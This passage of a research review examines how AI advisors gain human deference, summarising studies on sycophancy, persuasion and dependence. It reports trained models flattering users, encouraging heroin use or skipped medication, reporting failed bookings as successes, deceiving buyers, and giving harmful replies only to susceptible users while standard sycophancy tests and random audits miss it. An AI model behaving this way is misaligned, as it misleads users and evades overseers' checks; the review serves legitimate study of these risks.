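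In other conditions the system added an explanation, which was either plausible or so poor that it might mention cats when the statement was about humans. The kind of advice affected how many people accepted it, but often mattered less than whether they received a verdict at all. Moving a rating by a point or two is a weaker response than acting on advice. The system's wording was also modest, so the experiment shows the effect of an AI verdict more than the effect of exaggeration.

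An assertion without reasons can also be quite unpersuasive. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a single line stating the correct answer. On the last question, 17 percent of them switched, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. The line's influence also faded quickly when people received feedback. They sided with wrong hints in 29 percent of disagreements on the first question and 4 percent on the fourth. None of these experiments varied only an AI advisor's stated confidence, so the evidence that overconfidence alone increases deference to AI is indirect.

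### Flattery and agreement

People may mistake agreement for accuracy. Jones and colleagues describe research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people without feedback put more trust in advisors who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a reasonable test of accuracy if people are usually right themselves, but it favours an advisor that copies them. Suppose a patient is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, an advisor is right about 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree 66 percent of the time. An advisor that only repeats the patient's opinion will be right 70 percent of the time but agree every time, so a patient who judges advisors by agreement will prefer it.

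*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people are affected when an AI model takes their side in a personal dispute. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical model over eight turns.

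People who received support felt more in the right, by 62 percent in the imagined conflicts and 25 percent in the real ones. Their willingness to apologize or make amends was 28 and 10 percent lower. They also thought better of the advisor. Compared with people who received criticism, they gave these higher average ratings:

| Rating of the AI model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
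| Quality of its responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

These effects are consistent but fairly small. For the real conflicts, the difference in likelihood of returning was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The study measured intentions straight after a single exchange, so it can't show whether people came back or how long the extra trust lasted.

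The comparison also makes the benefit of flattery hard to isolate. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from people's dislike of an unfair critic. A balanced advisor might have earned as much trust as the flattering one.

The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional experiment with 801 people. The researchers told participants that the same kind of response came from either a person or an AI system, and the label did not significantly change how they judged the conflict. Flattery had more influence on people who considered its source objective. That is a problem because, in the preprint, people mentioned the model's objectivity about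 as often after flattery as after criticism.

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was also the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. They had a language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical arguments, false statements and flattery. Among conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, the odds of success were 1.83 times as high when the AI used flattery, with the other features held constant. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 65 percent.

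An advisor might flatter someone because they are already changing their mind, so the researchers also looked at its opening message alone. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.49 times the odds of success. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it caused people to switch. Flattery was not essential, since GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still won 83 percent of its first disagreements.

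People also don't always choose the advisor that agrees with them. Park and colleagues built their three AI advisors from each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. One recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, for reasons drawn from those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision. For example, it might tell someone who cares more about friends than achievement to skip a friend's birthday party and prepare for work, because sustaining a friendship means not overextending oneself.

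Across eight dilemmas, participants said they would ask this dissenting advisor 40 percent of the time, the advisor that agreed with them completely 31 percent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 percent. When they chose advisors for new tasks, they did not reliably prefer any of the three.

The researchers inferred people's preferred decisions from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advisor that seemed to oppose them. They also measured whom people would consult, not whose advice they would take. Still, the result is evidence that people don't simply prefer advisors who agree with them. It also suggests that an advisor can get users to hear out an unwelcome recommendation by appealing to their values, whether or not the recommendation is good.

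Agreement can grow without anyone planning it. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025) ran four studies in which 346 people advised a partner on whether a property's real price was above or below the one shown. Participants believed the partner was a person, but a computer program produced the responses. They shifted their advice towards the partner's opinion once they had seen it, even when they earned money for being accurate. When the partner began to accept or reject their advice, a reinforcement learning model with acceptance as the reward fitted their behaviour best. The participants drifted towards telling the partner what it would accept, as Williams and colleagues' language models did with simulated users.

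### Answers that look complete

A fluent answer with a full set of reasons can make further checking seem unnecessary. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematical arguments in 59 percent of conversations, while the humans used them in 13 percent. People did not spend long testing such arguments. Conversations in the first experiment lasted an average of 1.2 minutes of the five allowed.

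People also seem to have given an advisor less credit for being right when it explained its answers badly. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90 percent of people if it had been right four times and 55 percent if it had been right twice. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be chance. One possible reason is that the humans often gave poor explanations for correct answers, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Judging advisors this way is sensible if good explanations are a sign of competence, but it rewards any advisor that can make a lucky answer sound well founded.

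Resistance to persuasion depended more on willingness to think than on knowledge. In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale measuring how much they enjoy effortful thinking were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did better on the initial questions but were no harder to persuade.

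Detailed answers can also help people who know enough to test them. In the third experiment, in conversations without feedback about questions on which people felt confident, the AI won 81 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. When it gave only one-line hints on the same kind of question, it did no better with true hints, winning 25 percent of disagreements with them and 32 percent with false ones. The arguments therefore gave confident people a chance to notice what was wrong.

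That protection almost disappeared when people were unsure. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true positions had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when participants were 90 percent confident in their own answer, but only 1 point when they were 50 percent confident. People mostly ask for advice about things they are unsure of. The experiments can't show whether a fuller answer makes people less likely to look elsewhere, because the researchers excluded anyone who had consulted other sources.

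### Depending on the advisor

People may lose confidence in their own judgement when they stop using it. Oberman's driver, for example, could no longer check a strange route against memory. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI would talk an estimated 82 percent of people out of a correct first answer if they were 50 percent sure of it, and 60 percent if they were 90 percent sure. If relying on an advisor makes people less sure of themselves, it could also make them easier to mislead. But these figures compare people with different levels of confidence. They don't show that using an advisor lowers confidence, which would take a study lasting months.

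People can also lose other sources of advice. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations. In their preprint, the flattering models mentioned the other person in a dispute less often than the critical ones did. Someone who feels more in the right and less inclined to apologize may lose a friend who would have given a different opinion. Dependence could plausibly grow this way, but the experiments measured people's stated intentions, not their later behavior.

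Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates how a whole group could lose the habit of checking AI answers. Each of 400 simulated people repeatedly faces a task and either solves it alone, accepts an AI system's answer, or uses the answer and checks it. Checking takes effort but reveals how good the answer was. Someone who accepts an answer unchecked gets only a vague signal that tends to overstate its quality.

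Each person can also see what their contacts do, and accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive as more contacts do it. Biswas raised the strength of this social pull from 0 to 0.6, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, while keeping the tasks hard and the AI system equally poor. The share of people who checked fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent. Overreliance, which measures unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answers were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

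A simplified version shows how the process feeds on itself. Let *u* be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, *s* the strength of the social pull, *c* the advantage of being careful, and θ how decisively people pick the better option. The group settles where

*u* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(*su* − *c*))).

If θ is 10, *s* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.3, the share of a group that skips the checks will fall to about 7 percent if it starts slightly below half, and rise to about 93 percent if it starts slightly above. The two groups can have identical members and the same AI system, and differ only in the share who skipped the checks at the start.

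In the full simulation, where people differ from one another, checking declined smoothly as the social pull grew, with no such split. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse. Checking declined only when people saw others skipping the checks and found that persuasive. When they learned only from each other's results, their levels of trust became more alike but the average stayed the same.

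In the simulation, making checks visible led nearly everyone to resume checking, while making them easier raised the share who checked only from 4 to 12 percent. However, Biswas gave seeing others check more than three times the weight of seeing others not check, so this contrast partly reflects the chosen numbers. Biswas did not fit the model to data about real people. The mechanism could operate, for instance, if a clinic told patients how many others had followed its advisor's recommendations but not how many had first asked for a second opinion.

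### When people turn against an advisor

People sometimes abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which limits how much deference any of these methods can build. Biswas cites the best-known work on this reaction, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who named it algorithm aversion in 2015. Research that Sergeeva and colleagues review suggests that advisors gain a reputation slowly and lose it after a couple of bad suggestions, and that an automated advisor loses more trust than a person does for incorrect advice.

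The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this pattern. In the group whose advisor was right half the time, the AI won 74 percent of disagreements in the first conversation and 55 percent in the last. Human advisors with the same record went from 50 to 45 percent. The AI's share fell further, but it started so much higher that it still ended above the humans' share.

People rarely distrust an advisor completely. In studies of numerical estimates reviewed by Sergeeva and colleagues, advice that people had reason to think was perfect shifted their answers by almost 50 percent, and consistently bad advice shifted them by about 10 percent. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an advisor that had been right only half the time persuaded 80 percent of participants who were unsure of their answer.

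Abandoning an algorithm can also be a mistake. An advisor that is right 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of making at least one error in ten recommendations. A user who gives up at the first error will probably stop using it within ten recommendations, even if she is right only 70 percent of the time on her own. A good advisor therefore has a legitimate reason to try to keep users' trust, and a developer may be right to try to stop users from leaving after a single error.

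People also have to recognize an advisor's error before it can make them averse to the advisor. A back-pain patient who doesn't recover after the recommended physiotherapy may think the problem is her back rather than the advice, and ask the same advisor what to try next.

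## What trained and deployed AI systems have been found to do

If a clinic scored an AI advisor by how many of its recommendations patients accepted, a patient who returned to the advisor after a failed treatment would raise its score. Her return wouldn't show that training had taught the advisor to bring her back. Discussions of such systems often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

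The selection claim is that training on people's reactions favours outputs that raise deference. The investment claim is that a model has learned to raise deference because deference brings gains later, as in Oberman's model. The intent claim is that a model raises deference deliberately, and that what it writes is guided by an expectation of the user's future compliance.

Selection can happen without investment or intent, for instance when users reward flattery immediately. Researchers can support a claim of selection by comparing a model before and after training on user reactions. To support a claim of investment, they must show that the behaviour depends on later rewards, for instance by showing that it appears when training counts rewards over twenty turns but not over one. Intent is harder to establish because it concerns why the model produced an output, and a transcript records only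 the output.

### Training on simulated approval

The clearest evidence for selection comes from experiments by Williams and colleagues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. The method needs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which chat products collect for free.

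The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking assistant | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To report failures as successes, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To leave out the dangers |
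| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model encouraged him to do so.

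Most of these settings measure approval rather than deference. The advice setting most resembles a clinic because the simulated user decides what to do. In one example, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The trained model suggested trusting their gut, and the patient skipped the dose and reported feeling well. Training made users much more likely to take such harmful actions. The researchers didn't measure whether those users would follow the next piece of advice more readily, so the experiment shows growing influence over a single decision but not whether users come to rely on the model over time.

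Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin. The researchers therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement, and gave the model notes from each user's earlier conversations. The trained model gave harmful replies to the susceptible users and behaved normally with everyone else. In a demonstration, two users with nearly identical histories described losing their temper with kitchen staff and family. The model praised one user, whose notes suggested independence, for facing the problem, and told the other, whose notes suggested gullibility, to assert his dominance.

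An AI system can score highest by giving harmful answers only to susceptible users. Suppose that 2 percent of users are susceptible, and that a sound answer scores 0.5 with everyone, while a harmful one scores 0.9 with susceptible users and 0.1 with the rest. Giving everyone harmful answers would lower the average from 0.5 to about 0.12. Giving them only to the susceptible users would raise it to 0.508, which is a tiny gain but the highest average any policy can reach.

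In further tests, half of the users were susceptible. The model could learn to tell them from the rest by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first messages, or by how they replied on the second turn, although some of these cues were harder for it to use. An advisor that remembers its users could in principle learn to treat those who defer to it differently from those who check its advice, but the researchers did not test that.

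### What the tests and remedies missed

Standard tests barely detected the change. On one public test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible. Its scores on a second sycophancy test and on a test of toxic language also hardly changed.

Random checks would have been unreliable too. If 2 percent of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13 percent chance of finding no harmful ones. Test questions without notes about a user may never trigger the behaviour.

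Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, up to 75 percent of the data. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful replies, but it lowered the sycophancy score from 0.14 to 0.06, so a developer who relied on that score would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the veto they tried was clearly best. With the veto in place, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking. After an error, it told someone hoping to attend a film festival that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the overtly harmful conversations,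 but the model still learned harmful replies from borderline ones that got through.

The main weakness of these experiments is that language models played the users, and prompts made some of them reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues answer that only a small minority of real users need to react this way for the problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which training taught models to convince people of wrong answers. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

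### Winning an audience

A seller who competes for customers faces a similar pressure. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

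An AI judge then checked new messages for five kinds of harm, such as misrepresenting a product or inventing facts about a news event. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and kind of harm, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

Some of these increases are too small to be strong evidence. Qwen's share of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, or from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, which could be due to chance. The trained model also won only 50.08 percent of its contests against the untrained one, so the extra misrepresentation brought in almost no customers. The evidence is much stronger for the rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's false posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent while its posts became more popular.

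El and Zou also tested one trained Llama model on people, who preferred its product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). Its training on simulated customers therefore carried over to real people, but the test doesn't show that false claims caused their preference.

These results support the idea that training selects for whatever an audience prefers. They are weaker evidence about deference, because a customer who prefers one pitch to another isn't necessarily following advice because they trust its source. Each message also stood alone, so the training offered no later reward for building a relationship.

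### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

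OpenAI's checks before release and its trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

OpenAI trained a model on real users' reactions, and the model became more flattering. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the cause it gave was its own judgement. The episode also concerns flattery rather than deference. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly link the two, since people who received flattering replies trusted the model more.

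### Authority and approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these, using a language model to rate each conversation from none to severe.

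About one in 1,300 conversations with Claude (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Moderate cases were much more common when people sought personal advice. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 percent for health and under 1 percent for software development. The low overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many people use Claude for programming.

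Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people had acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people may never notice the harm or may not return to mention it.

The study's most direct evidence on deference concerns users who treated Claude as an authority. In mild cases, a user might call it the expert on some subject, and in severe cases, a user might promise to submit to its wisdom. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when users gave Claude more authority. Authority and emotional attachment were more strongly associated with actual harm than vulnerability or dependence were.

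This is a correlation, and the measure of authority is imperfect. The rating model also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master", which is nearly the opposite of deferring to it. These were the second most common type among the flagged conversations that the researchers sorted by role. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with their own values.

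Researchers analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true whether the potential disempowerment concerned users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings fell well below average when a conversation showed, often through the user's expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgements had gone against their values. Ratings stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief. Users seem to penalize the harm they notice, like the teammates in Yu and colleagues' card game, who lost trust only when they could see that the advice was bad. Training directly on these ratings would discourage advice that people regret, but reward responses that leave them with false beliefs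 they never discover.

Developers usually don't use users' ratings directly as the reward in training. They use scores from a preference model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large groups. Larger groups apply stronger selection, as longer training would.

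The share of disempowering replies barely changed. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering reply over an alternative, but overall it neither favoured nor penalized them strongly. This preference model seems to select for them much less than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

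The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise took months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden step. More people were asking about risky subjects, but rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to describe their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make these conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

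### Looking for a delayed payoff

The investment claim needs evidence that later rewards made the difference. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing this, by extending the training horizon to as many as 10 steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. But training became unstable at the longer horizons, and they concluded that their method was not good enough to take advantage of them, so the result leaves the claim open.

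Their setting with risky actions includes a delayed reward. The user acts on the advice, enjoys the result, and rates the rest of the conversation more generously, so a model that learned to steer the user's choice gained from the later ratings. But cultivation, as Oberman describes it, means giving up reward now to make the user more willing to follow later advice. The researchers didn't report whether steering the user lowered the immediate rating, and the later ratings rose because the user was pleased with the action, not because the user had become more deferential.

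Training over whole conversations can work better than it did for Williams and colleagues. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model play an estate agent trying to get a buyer to view a house. A second model played the buyer, and the researchers tracked how far the buyer's beliefs moved from the truth. If a house has no garage and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 50 to 90 percent, the error on that feature grows from 0.5 to 0.9. The sum of these changes across all features matched human judgements of deception better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79.

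The researchers used this score as a penalty when they trained a small Llama model on complete conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, deception fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Task success also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, though results varied widely between conversations. A reward calculated over a whole dialogue can thus change what a model writes during it.

They also trained a version only to succeed at the task. Its deception score was 0.44, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.42. It didn't become more successful either, so we can't tell from it what a seller would learn from training that worked.

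*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model held 1,000 four-turn conversations with a user played by GPT-4o, and an AI judge rated every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. Flattering feedback was among the three highest-scoring tactics, which each averaged above 3. Fostering dependency averaged between 2 and 3, and faking authority averaged below 1.

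Dependency and emotional blackmail appeared mostly in the later turns, after tactics that shaped how the user saw the problem, a sequence Yue and colleagues describe as a staged process. This timing is the reverse of what we would expect if the advisor were cultivating dependency as an investment. Oberman's advisor does all its cultivating at the start, when many rounds remain in which to benefit from it. Dependency that grows in the last of four turns leaves the advisor almost no time to benefit.

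Four-turn conversations are also a poor substitute for a two-year relationship. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately, without following users between them, so their data can't show whether an assistant's behavior made someone more compliant months later. Memory gives a product the opportunity to build reliance over time. The evidence about memory so far is limited to targeting in a simulation and OpenAI's remark about flattery, and neither concerns an advisor that gives up approval now to gain deference later.

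### Evidence about aims

Williams and colleagues also looked for intent by giving their trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation of the user. More often, the models justified whatever the training had rewarded, which the researchers compare to motivated reasoning in people. A model that encourages someone to skip their medication may thus argue that this is good for them, without mentioning ratings.

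Such reasoning is weak evidence of whether the model was pursuing approval as a goal. If the written reasons reflect what produced the reply, it was not. But the researchers suspect that this kind of training makes written reasoning reflect less faithfully how a model reaches its answers. A model could then pursue an aim it never writes down, or write about manipulation that had little effect on its reply.

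A person can also give a model its aim. In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues told two models to prioritise outcomes such as steering the user towards one option, prolonging the conversation or increasing the user's dependence. The dependency score of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from a Chinese developer, rose by 0.70. When they instead told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the score fell by 1.41. GPT-5.4 responded differently, and the simulated user's resistance to manipulation hardly changed under either instruction.

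An instruction to increase dependence gives the model that aim directly, so a rise in the score is no evidence that training produced it. The original 1,000 scenarios have a similar problem, because each included an instruction, hidden from the user, that set the assistant's main objective. The scores compare how models behave under such objectives and don't measure how often they foster dependence unprompted. The practical risk is that a company could get the same effect with a few lines in its assistant's instructions.

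Assigned roles complicate other results too. Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models without telling them to deceive and found deception in about 26 percent of turns. But the models had been assigned to persuade someone to view a house, adopt a healthy lifestyle or donate to charity, or to bargain over a set of items. Standard post-training, which makes a model follow instructions and often includes RLHF, had mixed effects. Deception rose from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger Llama model in the house task and fell from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller one on nutrition advice. Before post-training, models may have deceived less about houses because they were bad at selling them.

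The same caution applies to the market and board-game agents that exploited their reputations, although their conduct does suggest that intent is possible.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

No experiment or record described here directly shows a model accepting a lower rating now because greater deference would bring higher ratings later, or a deployed advisor adopting users' deference as a goal of its own. Several simpler explanations fit the observations.

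One explanation for this deference is that some people like to defer. Sharma and colleagues write that their results "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". In the conversations where Claude passed moral judgement, nearly all users had asked for it, and few disagreed. In those where Claude scripted people's messages and plans, users commonly asked what to do and accepted the reply as given. Jones and colleagues likewise found strong reliance in a first conversation, before an advisor had any chance to cultivate it.

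Users who like being told what to do could rate conversations highly whatever the assistant writes. Suppose they give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of their conversations, and everyone else does so 60 percent of the time. If they account for a tenth of all conversations but half of the flagged ones, the approval rate is 70 percent in flagged conversations and 62 percent overall. The gap then comes entirely from differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of ratings in every subject area, which makes the topic an unlikely explanation, but they could not observe how the same person would have rated a different reply.

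Immediate approval could also explain why the models trained by Williams and colleagues flattered users. Users rewarded flattery at once, so training could encourage it even if it counted only the immediate reward.

Some of the behaviour may also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from that text and how much from later training. A model trained on millions of friendly, agreeable exchanges may reassure people simply because that is how such conversations usually go.

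The selection claim is compatible with people wanting to defer. If people reward an assistant for making their decisions, training on their ratings will produce an assistant that makes more of them. Whether that is bad for a particular person depends on the decision. A user in acute crisis may need clear instructions, and Sharma and colleagues warn that putting empowerment first in such a case could delay help. But someone who asks whether to leave a marriage could also give a thumbs-up to a reply that settles the question after hearing only one side.

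## What makes deference earned: criteria and hard cases

A thumbs-up shows that a person liked a reply, but not that they were right to act on it. That depends partly on why they trusted the advisor. Earned credibility is based on an advisor's reliability and changes with it, but one of these conditions can hold without the other. For example, a patient may have excellent grounds for trusting the clinic's advisor and keep trusting it after the developer replaces it with a worse one.

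Five criteria could help to tell earned credibility from manufactured deference:

- Match: people follow the advice about as often as would serve them best.
- Sensitivity: people would follow the advice less if it became less accurate.
- Route: people came to trust the advisor because they met evidence that it is reliable.
- Openness: the advisor's conduct makes its advice easier to check, not harder.
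- Endorsement: people would still defer if they learned how their trust arose.

### Match and Sensitivity

The match criterion applies Lee and See's idea of calibration to behaviour. It has the most direct link to people's welfare, because relying too much or too little harms them regardless of how the trust arose.

How often a person should follow an advisor depends on how well they can spot its errors, as well as on the advisor's accuracy. If the advisor is right on 70 of 100 decisions, a user who can't tell which recommendations are wrong does best to follow all of them, while someone who can spot some of the errors should follow fewer.

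A person can also defer at the right rate by accident. Patients might follow an excellent advisor only because its name resembles that of an unrelated famous hospital. They would follow it as often as they should, but they would follow a dangerous advisor with the same name just as readily.

Sensitivity rules this case out. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use a similar condition to define warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A person's trust in an AI model is warranted if changing the model's capabilities would change the trust. Their example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But if the developer made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user's trust would stay the same, so it is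 unwarranted. A reliable model can attract unwarranted trust, and this causes no problems as long as the model stays reliable.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular commitment, which they call a contract, and that nobody can assess the trust without specifying the contract. A patient might trust an advisor to get doses right, or not to favour the treatments that earn the clinic most. She could quickly come to rely on the advisor less if it got doses wrong, but not if its advice had a commercial slant, because she would notice only the wrong doses.

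The saver's conflicted investment assistant, an example of the strategy in Sobel's theory of credibility, shows that Sensitivity is not enough. She is about as sensitive as a user can be, since she stops using the assistant after one bad recommendation, but by then she has lost her pension. Sensitivity limits how long people keep following an advisor that has become worse, but it can't protect them from the first serious error.

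Sensitivity can also be too slow to help. A patient who consults an advisor twice a year and needs ten consultations to notice a decline will take five years to notice it.

### Route

In ordinary speech, advisors earn trust by giving people grounds for it. Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of grounds. People may see that a system reasons in a way they already accept, much as they might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or they may see that it gets good results, as with a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A patient who knows no medicine can't judge the reasoning, however clearly the system presents it, so she has to rely on results or on an expert who has examined the system.

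An AI advisor's manner gives a user only weak grounds for deferring to it. A human doctor's calm may come from having treated the condition many times, but a language model can write calmly about a disease it knows nothing about. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of demonstrated competence.

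*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) draws a related distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. If the client then exercises more, both tactics may have contributed, and the paper gives no rule for dividing the credit.

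Good evidence can also go out of date. Suppose a patient has had three years of good results from an advisor, and the developer then replaces the underlying model. Her trust still meets the Route criterion because it arose in the best possible way, but her evidence is about a system she no longer uses.

### Openness and Endorsement

Openness is the only one of the five criteria that concerns the advisor's conduct alone. A reviewer can often judge it by reading what the advisor wrote, without knowing what the user was thinking. It also covers influence that involves no false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. An open advisor would mention how many flights landed safely. Carroll and colleagues also connect hidden influence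 with consent, because people can't agree to or resist an influence they don't know about.

Some manipulation is overt, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as an example. An advisor could list all its sources, give a patient a second doctor's phone number, and then write that it would be heartbroken if she abandoned their plan. She could easily check its advice, but she might still comply out of guilt.

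Openness can also be too demanding a criterion. A system that reads scans very accurately may be unable to explain any of its readings. It does nothing to make them harder to check, but it offers little help with checking beyond its results.

The endorsement criterion lets the person whose trust is in question decide whether it was earned. This helps with influences that provide no evidence but that people still welcome. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which tell most smokers nothing new but don't seem clearly manipulative. They also describe a person who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. In both cases, people could know exactly how the influence works and still want it.

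Endorsement relies on judgement that the advisor can influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants whom the model flattered felt more in the right and trusted the model more. Someone who discovers that an advisor won them over by praising their judgement may conclude that the praise was accurate.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their wishes in advance, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Comparing the answers could reveal some of this influence. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so a difference between the answers doesn't settle which deserves more weight.

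### Five hard cases

The criteria disagree most clearly in these cases:

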